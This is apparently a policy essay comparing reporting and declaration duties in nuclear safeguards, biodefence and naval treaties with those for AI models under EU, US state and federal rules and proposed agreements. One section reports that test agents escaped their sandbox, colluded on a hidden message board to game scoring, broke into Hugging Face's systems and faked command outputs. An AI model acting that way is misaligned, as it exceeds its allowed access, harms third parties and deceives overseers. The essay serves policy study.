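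Iran formally declared Natanz in February 2003. The 1976 rule had not required Iran to report a plant when construction began. The violations the IAEA later documented mainly concerned undeclared uranium, including some that Iran had imported in 1991 and used to test centrifuges.

Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 that same month, through an exchange of letters. Ford attributes this to fear of Security Council sanctions when the United States was about to invade Iraq. In March 2007, after the Council had imposed sanctions anyway, Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified version and going back to the 1976 one.

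### The plant near Qom

On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. The plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had known about it for some time. Iran probably wrote because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret, as American officials argued then.

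Inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed. Iran let the inspectors into every area, and what they saw matched the design information Iran had by then supplied. Iran said that it wanted a back-up in case Natanz was bombed, and that construction had begun after its atomic energy organisation received the site in the second half of 2007.

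That date mattered because Iran accepted that the modified Code had applied to it until March 2007. Satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the IAEA that design work on the plant had started in 2006. The images don't establish when Iran decided to build the plant, because Iran described Fordow as one of several shelters it had already prepared for various organisations, and the early digging may have had another purpose. The IAEA asked to see the project manager and the original drawings. Six years later Iran still had not given the agency all the information it wanted about the decision.

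A government can decide to build in a private meeting, which satellites cannot detect. A drafter could make the report due at the decision or before work begins on the ground, whichever comes first. Inspectors could then enforce the second date even if they never learned the first. This would not have fully resolved the Fordow case, because Iran converted an existing site. The rule would also need to cover changes of use.

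The table shows how much the choice of rule changed the warning time before 17 October 2011, when Iran moved the first nuclear material into Fordow, according to an IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2011).

| Basis for the report | Date of report | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Code, if Iran decided in 2006 | 31 December 2006 or earlier | At least 4 years 9 months |
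| Modified Code, if Iran decided in the second half of 2007 | 1 July to 31 December 2007 | 3 years 9 months to 4 years 3 months |
| Iran's actual letter | 21 September 2009 | 2 years 1 month |
| 1976 Code | 20 April 2011 | 180 days |

Iran's letter was nineteen months early under the 1976 rule but at least twenty months late under the modified rule, so each side could cite it as evidence for its case.

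The plant's purpose also changed after the early report. In October 2009 Iran declared that Fordow would enrich uranium up to 5%, a level suited to power reactors. It added research and development in September 2010, and in June 2011 it raised the level to 20%, at which point most of the work needed to reach weapons grade is done. Iran reported these changes, and inspectors could check the building against the latest declaration.

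The IAEA said the late notice left it less time to plan safeguards and made it less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants. The loss of confidence is harder to repair, because an inspection of Fordow can't show that there is no third site.

### Was Iran bound?

Iran originally argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified Code. The IAEA replied that under Article 39 of the safeguards agreement, the Subsidiary Arrangements could change only if both sides agreed, and that nothing in the safeguards agreement allowed a state to suspend them. Acton adds that parliament had not ratified the 1976 version either, although Iran accepted that version as binding. Iran had also changed its arrangements several times as Natanz grew, without consulting parliament. These facts seem to me to decisively answer the ratification argument.

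The American law professor Daniel Joyner argued more broadly that the Subsidiary Arrangements may not be legally binding on any state. They take effect by a simpler procedure than the safeguards agreement itself, so the parties may never have intended them to have the same force. Ford answers that the agreement repeatedly requires states to follow the procedures in the arrangements, and that safeguards would fail if every government could rewrite those procedures at will. Persbo (2010), in *Acton vs Joyner*, also considers the arrangements part of the agreement, while acknowledging that the text never explicitly states their legal force. A drafter can prevent this dispute by adding one sentence to the main agreement that makes the technical annexes binding and explains how a party may change them.

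Iran also cited its suspension of the modified Code when it kept inspectors away from a reactor under construction at Arak until August 2009. Ford points out that the Code governs when a state submits design information, but the right to check that information comes from the safeguards agreement.

Even if Iran was bound, the consequences of a late report were unclear. In March 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser called Iran's refusal to supply design information for its reactors "inconsistent with" its obligations, but found it difficult to conclude that this alone breached the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's board used the same phrase about Fordow that November but did not formally find Iran in non-compliance, a finding that would normally lead to a report to the Security Council. The board was stricter with Syria. In 2011 it found Syria in non-compliance for secretly building an undeclared reactor,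 which Israel had bombed in 2007.

In June 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified Code, which gave the duty a second legal basis. Iran rejected the order. It argued in a note, circulated by the IAEA as *Communication dated 14 December 2012 received from the Permanent Mission* (2012), that it had applied the modified Code voluntarily and had stopped because of the Council's "illegal" resolutions.

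Iran resumed reporting under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped again on 23 February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. Iran later argued, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), that the modified Code was one of the deal's measures, and that the deal allowed Iran to stop performing its commitments if the other parties failed to perform theirs. That argument works for promises Iran first made in 2015, but it works poorly for the modified Code, which Iran had accepted twelve years earlier.

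### Later sites and the position in 2026

By August 2010 Iran had announced plans for ten more enrichment plants and said it had chosen sites for five of them. It gave the IAEA no substantive answers to its questions about the plants. A year later Iran's nuclear chief reportedly said the country would need no new enrichment plants for two years. Design information would have helped other governments tell whether Iran had a construction programme or had only made a political announcement.

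Iran has also announced several new reactors since 2023. The IAEA director general's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), records that the agency has received no early design information for any of them. In 2024, Iran said it had supplied general information on its plans and would send the rest in due time.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The declaration has been of little use since. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. At Fordow, by contrast, inspectors entered the plant 35 days after Iran's letter.

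If the first notice must always include coordinates, a government that fears an attack on its declared sites will be more reluctant to report a location years before the plant can operate. Iran justified Fordow by the threat of an attack on Natanz, a declared site, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked declared sites. An earlier reporting trigger therefore worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

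In a resolution passed on 10 June 2026 by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, the IAEA's board insisted that modified Code 3.1 remains a legal obligation for Iran (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years according to Murphy (2026). Tehran rejected the legal basis of that decision (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). The report to the Council followed from a 2025 finding about undeclared nuclear material and activities, not from the dispute over Code 3.1. France, Germany, Britain and the United States raised the Code that week, complaining that Iran was ignoring it while developing new facilities (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

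Among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran does not apply the modified Code. This is good evidence that governments can accept a duty to report when they decide to build, but weaker evidence that the duty helps uncover a plant that a government is determined to hide. An exile group revealed Natanz. Foreign intelligence services found Fordow, and the rule's role there was to make Iran's late report a breach.

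### A report in stages

A single early report cannot contain much, because the design barely exists. Britain has drafted a rule that deals with this by asking for three reports. The UK government's *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), draft regulations laid before Parliament, would apply it to nuclear facilities that change their purpose, type, capacity or category of nuclear material. The operator would report to the national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation:

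1. preliminary design information, as soon as it has decided on the change
2. information based on the final design, at least 200 days before the work starts
3. information on the facility as built, at least 200 days before nuclear material first arrives

Suppose an operator decides on 1 March 2031 to turn a store into a fuel factory. Work starts on 1 January 2033 and the first uranium arrives on 1 January 2035. The preliminary report is due as soon as the operator decides, three years and ten months before the uranium arrives. The final design is due by 15 June 2032 and the as-built data by 15 June 2034. Under the 1976 Code, the operator would not have had to tell the regulator anything until 5 July 2034.

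The middle report is probably the most useful to inspectors, because they can still ask for a camera mount or a measuring point before the builders start. The last report delays operation, because an operator can't describe a facility as built until it is largely finished, and the facility can't receive its first material until about 200 days after that.

These are national rules for companies, and a regulator can enforce them far more easily than the IAEA can enforce a rule against a government. The sequence would still suit an international agreement. States would have to report little while secrets are most sensitive and plans least certain, and more as the secrets become less sensitive and the plans firmer.

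### Research without nuclear material

Ordinary safeguards cover nuclear material, so a state can develop a centrifuge for years without reporting it, as long as the machine contains no uranium. The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997, closes part of this gap. More than 140 states have such a protocol in force.

Article 2 requires a state to give the location and a general description of any research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds, authorises or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material. For private research, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to report only work on enrichment, reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used fuel) and certain kinds of nuclear waste. It must also submit its approved ten-year plans for the fuel cycle, including planned research.

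The protocol covers the development of processes and equipment but exempts theoretical and basic research. A state must declare a team testing a new centrifuge rotor, but probably not a physicist modelling gas flow for a journal article. The reports also do not cover the design of the weapon itself. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2005 that the agency had no general mandate to look for computer studies of weapons.

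Updates are due by 15 May for the previous calendar year. A project that starts on 1 January 2031 might therefore go undeclared until 15 May 2032, 500 days later, unless the ten-year plan already included it. This delay matters little for research that takes a decade to produce a working plant.

South Korea's first declaration, in August 2004, shows how such a duty can uncover work that a state should already have reported. While preparing the declaration, the government disclosed that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge, and officials found the experiment only when they had to ask their laboratories about related research. Because the experiment used nuclear material, South Korea should have reported it under ordinary safeguards four years earlier.

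Iran applied its Additional Protocol from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021 but never ratified it. In 2009, when it was not applying the protocol, Iran said it was doing no research on reprocessing, and the IAEA could confirm this at only two sites. In February 2010 Iran announced that it had laser enrichment technology, but it did not answer the agency's request for details. The protocol would have required Iran to say where any government laboratory was doing such work. Inspectors could then have compared Iran's list with scientific papers, purchases and intelligence, though the protocol could not have guaranteed that the list was truthful.

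### Annual forms on biodefence

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows research on protection against them. It has no inspectorate. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year, and in 1991 they extended the exchange to cover biodefence programmes in detail.

A state reports whether it has a biodefence research programme, what the programme is for and how much it costs. For each main facility, it gives the location, laboratory floor area at each containment level, staff numbers, publication policy and the types of organism studied. On another form, it reports past offensive and defensive programmes back to 1946. The forms are due by 15 April for the previous calendar year, so a state need not report a project begun on 1 January 2031 until 15 April 2032, 470 days later. The forms do not cover research that a state is only planning.

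Participation was very low at first. From 1987 to 1995, about 70 of the roughly 140 members submitted forms at least once, and only 11 did so every year. Around 2010, some 65 to 75 states took part each year, well under half of the membership, and the share reached about half in the early 2020s. A state with no programme can meet its duty by ticking "nothing to declare", so these figures overstate how much states disclose about biodefence.

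The Soviet Union took part from the beginning, but its forms contained no sign that it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other governments learned the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992, partly through the form on past activities, though American and British officials thought the account incomplete.

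The United States also left secret projects out of its forms. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet. Officials maintained that the work was defensive and therefore legal, which may well be right, but another state would find an undeclared bomblet test alarming.

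A defector exposed one of these omissions and journalists exposed the other, and the forms gave no warning of either. The forms are more useful for answering routine questions, such as why a country has opened a new high-containment laboratory, and for holding a state accountable for a specific declaration when others discover that it was false or incomplete.

### Warships before the keel

The second London Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936, limited the size and guns of warships but not their number. Each party had to report its yearly building programme to the others and send them each ship's main particulars, including displacement (weight), length, beam, draught, speed and guns, at least four months before laying the keel. It had to report again when it laid the keel and when it completed the ship.

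A battleship took around four years to build, so the notice gave more than four years' warning. The other parties could start building their own before the first was halfway finished.

Germany accepted similar rules in an agreement with Britain in July 1937, a year after it laid down the battleship *Bismarck*. It gave the ship's displacement as 35,000 tons (about 35,600 metric tonnes), the treaty limit. Its actual displacement was about 41,700 tonnes, 17% more.

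The British could count the guns and estimate the length, but they could not judge the weight as easily. At the waterline *Bismarck* was about 241 metres long and 36 metres wide. If the hull filled two-thirds of that rectangle, each extra metre of draught added about 241 × 36 × ⅔ × 1.025 ≈ 5,900 tonnes of displacement. (A cubic metre of seawater weighs 1.025 tonnes.) The hidden 6,100 tonnes would have pushed the ship only about a metre deeper. Fuel and stores could make as large a difference, so an observer on the quay would have needed to know what was on board.

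Germany reported a shallow draught to match the false weight. This misled some British naval planners, who took the draught as a sign that Germany was preparing to fight in the Baltic, where the approaches are shallow. The full extent of the deception became clear only after war had begun. But the report correctly disclosed that Germany was building a battleship with 15-inch guns, and Britain had about three years between the 1937 agreement and the ship's entry into service in August 1940. An inspection with access to the ship's loading records could have caught the lie about its weight, but the agreement did not provide for inspections.

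Japan had walked out of the London conference and had no obligation to report its shipbuilding. In November 1937 it laid down *Yamato*, which would displace about 64,000 tons. Three months later, the three signatories asked Japan for an assurance that it was not building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused, and they treated the refusal as grounds for raising their own limit to 45,000 tons.

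## When an AI model counts as in service, and what current laws report

The battleship *Bismarck* entered service in August 1940, four years after Germany laid its keel, and could not fight before then. A rule that makes a state report a ship on the day it enters service gives no warning, but the ship has done no harm by that day. AI models can have effects before they enter service. In 2026 an unreleased model broke into another company's computers during a test, and other models sped up the research of the company that had built them.

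### Use inside the developer

Internal deployment should count as entry into service if staff rely on the model for real work. Releasing an AI model is more like exporting a weapon than deploying one, and the F-22 is in service with the US Air Force even though the United States has never exported it.

A reporting rule should separate testing from use by what happens to the model's output. Otherwise, a developer could object that its staff try out new versions constantly and that reporting each trial would produce hundreds of meaningless declarations. An engineer who gives a model a planted bug to find is testing it, but if the engineer has the model repair the company's own software and keeps the repair, the model is in use. Companies can date the start of use, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview.

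A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a company that reports internal use shows its competitors how far ahead it is, and a government that passes the report on shows its rivals the same thing. This trade-off between transparency and security is a reason to keep the first report short.

### A test that reached other computers

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, meaning each copy worked through its task alone with software tools. Each agent was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The main model was a research prototype for internal use only, and OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the model.

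According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the internet on 8 July by exploiting a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold material that would help with their exercises. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July, thirteen days after the agents reached the internet.

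Outside investigators read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions, including their written reasoning, for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to a summary of the same title by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could trick the scoring. Nearly all of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and roughly 5% came from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

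An evaluation is not real use, so this activity would not have counted as entry into service even under a definition that includes internal deployment, yet the agents compromised another company. A prototype missile can also go astray, but it flies once while a launch crew watches, whereas these agents worked for days before anyone responsible understood what they were doing.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent that could not open the files it needed had already tried to get out through the same service. By 26 May, 56 days before OpenAI's public disclosure in July, agents had reached the internet. Of the possible reporting triggers, only the decision to train and the start of the training run come before all these events.

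Other governments would have learned from a declaration at the start of training that the model was coming, but not that the break-in would happen, because OpenAI did not foresee it. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the message board, and the staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A rule about new models therefore needs a separate duty to report incidents.

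That duty has to cover tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require reports of a short list of events, including loss of control. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, these events would have to be reported only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The break-in happened during structured testing, so the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report it, even though the bill's sponsors cited it as an example.

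### Faster research before release

Using a model internally can also speed up development of the next one, even if nothing goes wrong. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's eleven-week study, from August to October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

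The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

Warning time depends heavily on where in this range the true figure falls. Suppose a government expects a rival's models to reach some dangerous ability in 24 months at the old pace. They would reach it in almost 22 months at 1.1 times that pace, 12 months at twice that pace, and about 8 months at 2.9 times that pace.

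A government that watched only released models could misread the trend. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Including the recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outside observers could therefore see most of the acceleration but not its cause.

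Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold based on acceleration, which a reporting rule could also use as a trigger. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress, not of what it had observed in current models.

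There was a similar disagreement about the models Anthropic had in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company and an evaluator with access to its private data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, two rival governments will too. The start of internal use is a better trigger for reporting because it happens on a specific date.

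Outsiders also have few ways to check METR's result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

### Updates, copies and components

New START's negotiators could define a new type of missile by a 3% change in length because inspectors could measure the missile. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is the compute used in further training, measured in FLOP. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on its AI law use this measure for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.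 Since developers increasingly improve models after the first training run with techniques that use less compute, a much more capable version could stay well below that threshold.

Under the guidelines, an AI model that its original developer trains further still counts as the same model. One notice can therefore cover years of improvements by that developer, much as one declaration can cover an F-35 through every upgrade.

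Counting copies doesn't help much either. In the OpenAI incident, a declaration would have listed two models if it counted types, or 1,200 agents if it counted units.

Both kinds of reporting may fail to show that a model has been built into a weapon. Suppose a company reports a new model to the European Commission in 2031, and in 2033 an army installs it in the computer that aims its tanks' guns. The company's notice would not mention tanks, because nobody had planned that use in 2031. The army would not list the model in its Vienna Document entry, because the data sheet for a tank has no field for software.

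### The European Union: two weeks' notice during training

Of the laws now in force, the EU's AI Act requires reporting at the earliest stage of development. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to this duty. The Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

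Developers can give notice this early because they plan the size of a training run in advance, according to the Act's preamble (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). The preamble adds that early notice helps the Commission's AI Office anticipate new models before they reach the market. Early notice is especially useful for models whose parameters the developer plans to publish, because the rules are harder to enforce after publication.

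The words "becomes known" leave some room for delay. A company that approves a budget for 10²⁶ FLOP already knows that the model will pass 10²⁵. But it could argue that it might still cancel the run, and wait to report until the total passes the threshold. A drafter could avoid the dispute by naming an event, such as budget approval or the first day of training.

The duty is less clear for a model that the developer never sells. Holistic AI's *Article 2*, a copy of the Act's article on scope as amended in 2026, excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The Commission's FAQ describes the notices as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". OpenAI had no plans to release its research prototype, so on this reading it did not have to report the model.

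A company that builds a systemic-risk model into its own internal software might, however, have placed it on the market in the legal sense. The AI Act's preamble exempts models that a developer uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, systemic-risk models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also states that the internal-use exception does not apply to them.

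Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) finds four readings of the Act that would cover internal deployment, but calls the matter an open question. The main exception is for models developed and used solely for scientific research. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, considers this exception narrow because it would not cover research aimed at a product. I expect developers to claim it for almost any prototype, and a court might have to decide whether it applies. Even Apollo's broader readings require some link to the EU, such as staff there who use the model or its output, so a model used only by employees in California would probably fall outside the Act.

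### California and New York: release, internal risk and incidents

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later training. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys such a model or a substantially modified version of one. The law counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation.

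The law deals with internal use separately. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their models, in the wording that Apollo Research quotes. They send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that explicitly mention internal use. A summary of risks is much less than an announcement that a particular model has come into use. It can arrive three months after that use began and need not describe the training run.

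Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, though a lawyer could argue either side. It injured nobody, which rules out most of the definition. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. More than 7% of the records that Greenblatt's team examined contained deliberately faked command outputs, but the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

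New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law's definitions closer to California's and removed what would have been the clearest rule on internal deployment. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

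### The US federal government: from planned training to early access

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required reporting earlier in development than any law now in force. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies about "ongoing or planned activities" in training models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was 10²³ FLOP. Companies also had to report who held the parameters, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power.

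In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports on any such training run planned for the next six months. The duty to report planned training had lasted less than fifteen months when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, so developers have good reason to treat the framework as not fully voluntary. Access lets officials test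 the model themselves, which a written notice does not, but it comes after training and probably after internal use has begun.

A hypothetical example shows the difference in timing. A company decides on 1 March 2031 to train a model with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the run takes 52 days, from 1 May to 22 June. Staff start using the model for real work on 1 August, and the company releases it in the United States and the EU on 1 October. The table shows the case where the company reports as late as each rule allows, the proposed quarterly rule is in force, and officials get the full 30 days' access.

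| Rule | Date of report | Warning time before internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if the company "knows" when it decides | 15 March 2031 | 139 days |
| 2023 US order, with the proposed quarterly rule | 15 April 2031 | 108 days |
| EU, if the company "knows" only when the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP | 17 May 2031 | 76 days |
| 2026 US framework | 1 September 2031 | Minus 31 days |
| California's release report | 1 October 2031 | Minus 61 days |

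The two readings of the EU rule differ by 63 days, which is longer than the training run. If the company never released the model, the last two rows would not apply and the EU notice would be open to dispute. Only the 2023 order would clearly have covered the model.

### Military and classified work

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor does the work. According to a passage of the preamble reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, a civilian system also falls outside the Act when someone uses it for such a purpose. The civilian version remains covered, so the Commission could know a great deal about a model without learning that an army had adopted it. If a company trained a model solely for a defence ministry, the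 Commission would probably not learn of it at all.

SB 53 has no general exemption for military contractors. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and companies may redact what they publish to protect national security. Neither California nor New York can require the Pentagon to report its own models, because American states cannot regulate the federal government.

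The reporting section of the 2023 order did not exempt a company's military work, but it was written for companies, so it might not have covered a model trained by a government laboratory. Outsiders can't tell how the 2026 framework treats either case. The administration was still declining to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

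Arms agreements, by contrast, require reports on the armed forces' tanks and aircraft but not on civilian technology. A classified model that a government trains for intelligence analysis or military planning is not reported under either AI laws or arms agreements, although it may be the model other states would most like to know about.

### Why a company's report is not a declaration

Companies send these reports to their regulators, while a declaration goes to other states, which can ask questions and, under some agreements, send inspectors. If OpenAI files a summary with California, China's government does not receive it and has no right to request it. The American government has made no commitment to China about the summary, so it breaks none if the summary is false.

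Companies may refuse information even to friendly governments. In November 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and its redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not supply the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Under an agreement between states, Britain could have asked the American government, which would have had some duty to reply.

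The EU's arrangement comes closest to an international one. Any company that sells a large enough model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, must notify the Commission, which must publish a list of systemic-risk models that other governments can read, while protecting trade secrets. But a company can avoid the duty to notify by staying out of the European market. The Commission also does not notify the United States or China of models that European governments build for their own forces. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI would not fill this gap, because they cover services for the public in China and exclude internal use.

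Domestic reports still matter because a government can only declare what it knows. In nuclear safeguards, a plant's operator reports to a national regulator, and the state then reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the 2023 order, the United States was building a similar system for the first step in AI, with companies reporting to the government. If it agreed today to declare planned training runs to other states, it would first have to once again require its companies to report them.

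## What proposed AI agreements would have states declare

No treaty in force requires one state to tell another about its AI models. Several proposals would, but they differ on when states must report, mainly because their supporters fear different things. People who work on military AI worry that a government will misread a neighbour's new drone, so they want states to report weapons once armed forces have deployed them. Others worry that a future model could escape human control, and they want notice before training because they expect a report at deployment to come too late.

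### Reporting weapons that contain AI

Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, takes the Vienna Document as a model. Miotto argues that if a state starts flying drones with AI navigation along its border, its neighbours may care less about whether the software works than about why the drones are there and whether the state's military posture has changed. The state can answer those questions without opening the software to inspection. It would probably refuse an inspection, because revealing how its AI fails would show its enemies how to beat it. Even a willing government could not prove much, because engineers lack reliable ways to confirm that such systems behave as designed.

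Under this proposal, a state that deploys a new type of weapon containing AI would demonstrate it to the others. The state might show an armoured vehicle planning a route and steering around an obstacle, while keeping the algorithm and training data secret. In the yearly exchange on defence planning, states could volunteer estimates of their spending on military AI research and describe new weapons and doctrines that rely on AI. If an AI system failed and a drone strayed across a border, its owner would explain the incident through the document's existing contact points. States would also log the place, the type of weapon and the nature of the failure in a shared record.

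States would give notice before a weapon enters service only in their defence-planning data, which would be voluntary and probably as vague as the existing research budgets. An army that installs route-planning software in vehicles it declared ten years ago would not have to demonstrate them, because they would be at most a new version of a declared vehicle. Miotto also limits the proposal to weapons that the Vienna Document covers, which may exclude the drones in the proposal's own examples. A drafter could add drones to the covered weapons and require a demonstration whenever software gives an existing weapon a new function from an agreed list, such as choosing its own targets.

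Miotto doesn't expect states to revise the Vienna Document soon and therefore proposes voluntary measures. OSCE states set a precedent between 2013 and 2016, when they agreed on sixteen voluntary cyber security measures, including exchanges of doctrine. From 2019 to 2021 they also discussed updating the Vienna Document for military AI, but those formal talks have since lapsed.

Other proposals for military AI focus on accidents. Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Miotto also reviews proposals for hotlines, joint crisis exercises and published "system cards" that describe a model's abilities and limits. These measures could calm a crisis, but they would not give neighbouring states advance notice of a new weapon.

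Diplomatic texts would have states declare even less. In a December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and a resolution a year later arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026. At the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, according to Reuters. The United States and China did not. The principles encourage governments to share information about their oversight arrangements where national security allows, but neither they nor the resolutions require a government to name a weapon.

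Deployment is a practical point at which to require a declaration because an army knows what it has fielded, can show it without revealing the design, and doesn't depend on a private developer for the information. It also suits the danger that a drone will stray over a border, which can't happen while the drone is in a laboratory. But a deployment rule gives almost no warning of a general-purpose model, which may do damage before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's prototype did. Supporters can reply that much military AI is small and specialised, so a rule about large training runs would miss it. That is a good reason to have a deployment rule, but it doesn't show that states can do without the rule on training runs.

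### Notice before training

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by scientists who advise the Secretary-General, describes a simple form of early notice:

1. A developer notifies its own government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model.
2. The company that supplies the computing power checks that the developer has done so.
3. Only then does the supplier give the developer access to enough chips for the run.

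The rule would at first apply only to large training runs. The advisers compare the supplier to a bank, which has to verify its customers' identities. They favour monitoring computing power because large runs need a great deal of it, and because chips take up space, can be counted and come from very few manufacturers. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

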